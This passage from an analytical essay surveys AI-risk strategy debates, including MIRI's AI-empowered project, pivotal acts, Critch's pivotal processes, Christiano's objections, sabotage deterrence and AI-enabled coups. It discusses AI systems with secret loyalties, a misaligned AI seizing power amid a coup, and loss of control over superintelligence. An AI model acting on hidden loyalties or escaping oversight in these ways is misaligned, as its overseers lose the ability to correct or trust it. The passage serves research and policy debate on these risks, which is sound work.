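| US National Project | AI-empowered project or sovereign AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | None | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | None | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Light-Touch is roughly the world of 2025, in which private companies led and governments intervened little. These are the judgments of Barnett and Scher, who strongly favor the Halt. Their judgments mark a change from 2015, when MIRI's director leaned slightly toward AI, although they speak for their team and not for MIRI as a whole.

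The US National Project ends like an AI-empowered project, with the government using a decisive advantage to shut down competing AI projects. But in the usual version, the government races to build superintelligence by having AIs do AI research, which is the process that an AI-empowered project is supposed to prevent.

But Barnett and Scher also consider a more modest version very close to Dewey's. They suggest that it "may be much safer" for a project to aim at one specific strategic capability, because its AI could then be less intelligent. For example, AI that can replace human workers could give its owner a large economic lead without pushing AI capabilities any higher, and the owner might be able to use that lead to gain stable control. They also ask whether a project could succeed without violence, for instance by demonstrating what it can do, promising to share the benefits, or convincing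 other countries that the risk of misalignment is high.

The high rating for loss of control should therefore be lower for a project that actually limits its AI. The ratings for war and lock-in should probably stay high, because those risks come from one country's dominance over the others, not from the kind of AI it uses. A limited AI is also more likely to fail. Barnett and Scher warn that even a superintelligence might be unable to stop a nuclear power from striking back, and a weaker system would presumably be less likely to succeed.

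### Sabotage by rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would not let a national project get that far. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others will sabotage the effort before it succeeds, because waiting to find out what that state would do with a monopoly is too dangerous. They say sabotage is relatively easy and could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

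If they are right, an AI-empowered project would need the consent, or at least the tolerance, of every country able to wreck its computers, and it would lose much of its advantage over international coordination.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would be stable. Rivals must be able to notice a dangerous project and disable it before it succeeds. If they take four months to notice and two more to act, a project that needs only five months will finish before they can stop it. Security at the major AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the projects and sabotage them. This may be possible while frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. A project with a limited AI might be especially hard to detect, since it may need less computing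 power and could pass for ordinary commercial work.

They also argue that deterrence does not solve the control problem, because even if the United States and China credibly promised not to seek dominance over each other, both could still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Sabotage also has drawbacks. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi reviews a list of technical tasks connected with the proposal and identifies preparing cyberattacks on data centers as the only one that is "not obviously a net positive idea".

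Countries could make the standoff more stable by letting each other monitor AI work, as the Treaty on Open Skies let them fly over each other's territory. They could also dismantle some data centers so that a secret project would take longer, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher point out that a standoff with these additions begins to look like their Off Switch. The threat of sabotage therefore seems more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a way to end the risk period.

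### The state of coordination

Proposals for such a deal have become more concrete. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that calls for an agreement among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would scale up slowly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work.

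Earlier agreements between the two governments fell far short of such a deal. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which recognized that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A ban would need inspections and a limit on what companies may build, and neither statement commits anyone to these.

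The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a mixture of strategies in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Countries would agree to ban the most dangerous systems but continue building limited AI. The proposal uses limited AI, as Dewey's AI-empowered project does, but governments would enforce the ban, so nobody would have to gain a decisive advantage. Limited AI could provide many of the benefits that would otherwise tempt countries to cheat, and it might help inspectors catch those that do. But the proposal still depends on agreement among the major powers, which the AI-empowered project was meant to make unnecessary.

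## The later debate over pivotal acts

People who doubted that the major powers would agree in time kept looking for an action that a single group could take with AI, which many of them came to call a pivotal act. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, the online encyclopedia he helped create, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers at first also used "pivotal" for catastrophes. By late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that ensure success or make it far more likely, because they had no other precise term for actions that do this.

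### An act and an actor

The definition is deliberately strict because, with enough intermediate steps, someone can connect almost anything to the fate of the world, including a paper on unemployed truck drivers (unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI). Arbital illustrates the definition with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, and the game ends well with a red ace and badly with a black one. An event that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, is on the list of things that don't count. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, and the proof did nothing to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

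Some pivotal acts would not interfere with rival projects. For example, a limited AI might scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would get about 27 years of thinking time per day to work on the control problem, though they might still fail to solve it. But the candidates also include an AI that prevents every hostile superintelligence, perhaps only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage, which is very close to the aim of Dewey's project.

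The main difference is that a pivotal act is an action, while an AI-empowered project is a group of people. The project might carry out one decisive act and disband, or it might police AI work for decades without any single decisive act. If its act prevents superintelligence only temporarily, somebody has to keep preventing it, which the word "act" makes easy to forget. A sovereign AI could also perform a pivotal act, so the two ideas overlap without either containing the other.

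They do call for the same kind of machine. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a version of Bostrom's genie that can finish each order with a bounded amount of effort. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, and its builders can limit its power to what the tasks require. According to the entry, aiming for such a system instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

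In the discussion below the entry, Paul Christiano doubted that the reduction was worthwhile. He thought an AI that has to consult people on every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical, especially if those people needed advice from other AIs that also had to consult people. He preferred an AI that usually predicts what its users would say and only occasionally asks. His opponent, evidently Yudkowsky, thought it more likely than not that an AI that decides for itself what is good in the long term is much harder to build than one that carries out orders cautiously. Both could be right. A project that polices the world has to make many decisions, and if its AI starts guessing people's answers to save time, it becomes more like the sovereign AI the project meant to avoid.

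### MIRI's 2017 plan

MIRI (2017) built a strategy around this kind of AI in its December fundraising appeal. It started from a good long-run future and reasoned backward, asking at each step what would most likely have made the previous one possible:

1. Humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what a good future looks like, because anyone who decides in a hurry will probably get it wrong.
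2. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
3. Ending it requires some new technology.
4. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have AI carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
5. This requires a "minimal aligned AGI", one with only the capabilities those tasks need.
6. Its developers must understand in detail how it works, and they need a large enough lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety.
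7. Leading researchers must therefore steer early toward designs that are easy to understand and align.

MIRI intended its own research to help with the last step. It described an "AI-empowered project" that carries out the tasks that end the risk period. Dewey had used the same phrase, and Soares, who ran MIRI, had mostly agreed with Dewey's chapter two years earlier. But the appeal doesn't name Dewey, so it is unclear whether MIRI took the idea from him.

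Some readers took "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was recommending the least possible safety work. Bensinger (2018), in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that developers should do as much safety work as they can and keep the system's capabilities to a minimum, since each extra capability is one more thing to align. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the AI turns out much smarter than intended. In the comments, someone replying on MIRI's behalf distinguished an AI that doesn't search for solutions to problems its builders don't want solved from one that does search but lacks the hardware to find them, and said only the first kind seemed promising. A project that limits its AI only by restricting its computing power therefore relies on the weaker kind of limit.

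MIRI also said the project needed strong security, secrecy about its research, a commitment to the common good and a "trustworthy command". According to the comments, everyone in the chain of command should understand how dangerous the work is, and non-technical leaders shouldn't be able to interfere if the technical leaders decide to delete the code or abandon the project. MIRI did not believe any project in 2017 met all its conditions.

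### Is an AI that is weak enough to be safe too weak to help?

Five years later, Yudkowsky argued that even the minimum was too powerful to be safe by default. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes the core of the argument from *AGI Ruin*, an essay Yudkowsky published that June. If an AI is too weak to be dangerous, people can probably already do whatever it can do. But people can't currently stop everyone from building AGI, because the developers who don't want to stop are about as capable as those who want to stop them. An AI that could stop them would have to do things its builders couldn't work out for themselves, so it wouldn't be weak enough to be safe by default. His example was an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He said this was a mild overestimate of the power required, and that he didn't actually advocate it. He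 argued that anything gentler, such as having a chatbot improve public debate, would leave some other company free to destroy the world six months later.

He concluded that "there are no pivotal weak acts". Dewey can accept most of this, since he proposed to solve some form of the control problem. The argument rules out an AI-empowered project whose AI is inherently harmless, but not one whose AI is dangerous and well controlled.

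It is doubtful, however, that a weak AI could do only what people can already do. It may do things that people could do in principle but never have time for, such as reading every line of a rival's software. An AI can also be far better than people at one thing and still be controllable. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are probably an example, since nobody reported losing control of a model while finding them. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that neither these flaws nor the Riemann hypothesis result ended any AI project. The hard part is turning such results into lasting power over every other developer, and success in mathematics is only weak evidence that a limited AI could do that.

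His claim that the opposing sides are about equally capable also depends on who they are. It is roughly true of two companies, or of the United States and China, but not of a superpower and a small company. One commenter on Critch's earlier post, discussed below, suggested that technical and political ability can substitute for each other. Unlimited technical ability would remove the need for political support, just as already ruling the world would remove the need for AI, but a realistic plan would combine some of each. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against a small private project and weaker against one backed by a powerful state, which could succeed with a less capable AI.

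### Critch's case against planning such an act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought the intention to carry out a pivotal act was harmful even if nobody ever acted on it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), he considers a developer that plans to use safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, through hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, mass media campaigns or threats. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated this, and others whose jokes about it were hard to tell apart from advocacy.

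The developer would have to hire people willing to take a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it. As it grew, its members would begin to suspect colleagues who disagreed with the plan. If it gained a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them, and might do something rash. Departing employees would tell other companies about the plan. Those companies would fear for their property and physical safety, and would race harder and take more risks. Critch later added that the head of such a company would also have reason to worry about the staff, because an engineer willing to break the law for the greater good might walk out with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive.

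Critch also rejected the argument behind the plan. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world allowed unsafe projects to continue, one of them probably would. But he didn't think it followed that the first group to build safe AGI must stop the others itself. Long before it built AGI, the group could demonstrate surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who could help to regulate the technology. He even thought that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AGI companies to plan it.

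A commenter replied that this wasn't a fallacy. In the commenter's view, people who favored pivotal acts were much more pessimistic about convincing institutions such as the UN, and "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter agreed that advocating unilateral force was dangerous, and thought that urging it on companies the advocates had little influence over might be the worst of both worlds.

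Critch's objections clearly apply to a private AI-empowered project that intends to use force. They apply less to a project that works under a government and is open to inspection, or to one that plans to use persuasion instead. But even a government's project would frighten other governments, which is the same problem on a larger scale.

### Pivotal processes

In June 2022 Critch proposed an alternative he called a pivotal process, in which many states and companies bring about the same result piece by piece. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any hardware that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part of it in their own territory. Critch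 granted that the process would require solving many coordination problems, and he didn't predict success. But he thought it would be safer than a pivotal act, because the world would change gradually, and more practical, because it would alarm fewer people.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He wrote that he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such things are.

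Other commenters discussed whether anyone could build the monitoring system. One, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, described a design with simple, locked-down components and human review of every alarm, but doubted that anyone could say what evidence of a rogue AI would look like. Another feared that attackers could exploit frequent updates to the detectors, but that without updates the detectors would fall behind the AIs they were meant to detect. An AI-empowered project would face the same difficulty in finding every unsafe project.

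In a longer comment, another participant defended the search for pivotal acts. The commenter was happy to look for options less extreme than burning GPUs, and to choose a process if that turned out best, but didn't want to rule out single acts in advance. The commenter argued that a plan with many actors and layers may hide its flaws, and that committees are slow. The commenter also distinguished between a project being unlikely to cause harm itself and its decisions reducing harm overall, both of which can be called "safer". When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AI project that refuses to act may be less likely to cause a catastrophe itself but leave one more likely to happen.

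This is a fair point, but, like the earlier break-even calculation, it favors action only if humanity is unlikely to survive without an attempt. The commenter expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless somebody intervened. Someone else replied that thinking in terms of pivotal acts hides the possibility that many small changes could together put the world on a better course.

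### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano (2022) called the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". He argued that aligned AI could reduce the risk through several contributions, none of which has to be decisive: advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

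An extension of the decay model shows how this could work. If each project carries a 1 percent risk, a measure that cuts the risk by a fifth raises the chance of surviving 100 projects from 37 to 45 percent, which is useful but hardly pivotal. Ten such measures together raise the chance to 90 percent. But if the risk then stays constant, the chance of surviving 1,000 projects is only 34 percent. Christiano's approach therefore has to keep reducing the risk, or gain enough time for someone to end it. He expected AI to speed up alignment research substantially before it became catastrophically dangerous, so he had some reason to think the improvements would continue. He also disputed Yudkowsky's view that people couldn't check an AI's proposals, arguing that in almost every field of research, verifying a solution is much easier than finding one.

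Christiano was even more critical of using a decisive advantage to impose a limited policy, such as a cap on powerful computers. Anyone strong enough to impose the cap could also dictate a new world order, so states would rightly see this as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how effectively governments would respond. He had little faith in governments otherwise, and agreed that a ban on powerful AI would require a kind of coordination that has often failed. But he thought the chance of changing policy by ordinary means was much higher than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

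This is a serious objection to Dewey's strategy, because the AI-empowered project also needs that excess of power. It can promise to use the power only against unsafe AI, but other states can't verify that it will keep the promise.

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2023) also does not rely on a pivotal act. Holden Karnofsky, who discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic, recommends work on alignment, safety standards, information security and careful AI companies. Partial success in any of these would help somewhat. He hopes that cautious developers will come to outnumber and restrain the others, and he imagines that this could extend to the United States enforcing safety standards abroad with sanctions, cyberwarfare "or even more drastic measures". If the United States used AI for this enforcement, the result would look a lot like a government-run AI-empowered project.

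### Who controls an obedient AI?

Even a project that avoids all these dangers leaves its members with an obedient AI and power over everyone else. Arbital describes temptation as the obvious disadvantage of an AI that takes orders. The builders of a sovereign AI face it mainly during development, when they may not yet have special power, but the users of a task-directed AI face it for as long as they use it. In Soares's 2015 question session, someone asked how likely it was that a totalitarian "New World Order" would seize an AGI for its own purposes. Bensinger wouldn't rule it out, though he didn't think past technology had tended to make the average state more totalitarian. The question prompted the trade-off described earlier, that an AI that accepts correction from good users will also obey bad ones.

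*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The people most likely to do this are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators have historically needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could remove this check.

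Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from the report's publisher, gives three reasons why advanced AI would make a coup easier:

- An AI workforce could be loyal only to the institution's leaders.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at things like weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense.

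The first and third almost describe a successful AI-empowered project, which needs both an AI that does what its leaders want and abilities that nobody else has. The second is a danger if one member tampers with the AI before the others notice.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, increase their oversight of the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. An AI-empowered project could adopt the rules and audits without giving up much. Sharing its systems would be harder, because MIRI's version of the plan depends on secrecy and a large lead. A project could perhaps give access to a court or a legislative committee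 but not to rivals, though each additional person with access could leak.

One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. If so, abuse of power and loss of control are not separate risks, and a project cannot trade one off against the other.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, prompted a different worry in 2026. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that other companies' models, and eventually openly available ones, will have similar abilities. A small group could then disrupt important digital infrastructure at a critical moment without overwhelming force. This is bad for an AI-empowered project because dangerous power becomes easier to get, and the project is less able to keep a monopoly on it.

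### Where the debate stands

MIRI has largely given up on the 2017 scenario. MIRI (2024) reported that in 2023 it had begun pursuing an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI as one of its main objectives, because policymakers were taking the risk of extinction more seriously. It still hoped for a "megaproject" to end the acute risk period, so its methods had changed more than its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to MIRI (2025), its governance staff were working out how to make such a halt effective, including whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI.

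Others still want AI to do much of the work of reducing AI risk. In *AI for AI Safety* (March 2025), which links to Critch's post on pivotal processes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for using AI labor to improve safety research, risk evaluation and society's ability to restrain dangerous development. His approach, like Dewey's, requires AI that is capable enough to help and still under control, but many institutions could use it without any of them gaining a decisive advantage, which is not true of Dewey's project.

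*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* revisits MIRI's plan, from around 2013, to build a world-altering AI with good values. Its author, who argued with Yudkowsky about the plan at the time, expects defenders to say that it was worth a try because nobody then knew how hard alignment would be. A passage in the same debate predicts that a joint project, a democratic "CERN for AI" modeled on the European physics laboratory, would have fairer procedures but probably turn out worse. A few key people would still end up in a position to seize power, and the project would still endanger a world that mostly didn't want it. If it paused to wait for global consensus, someone else would build the AI in the meantime.
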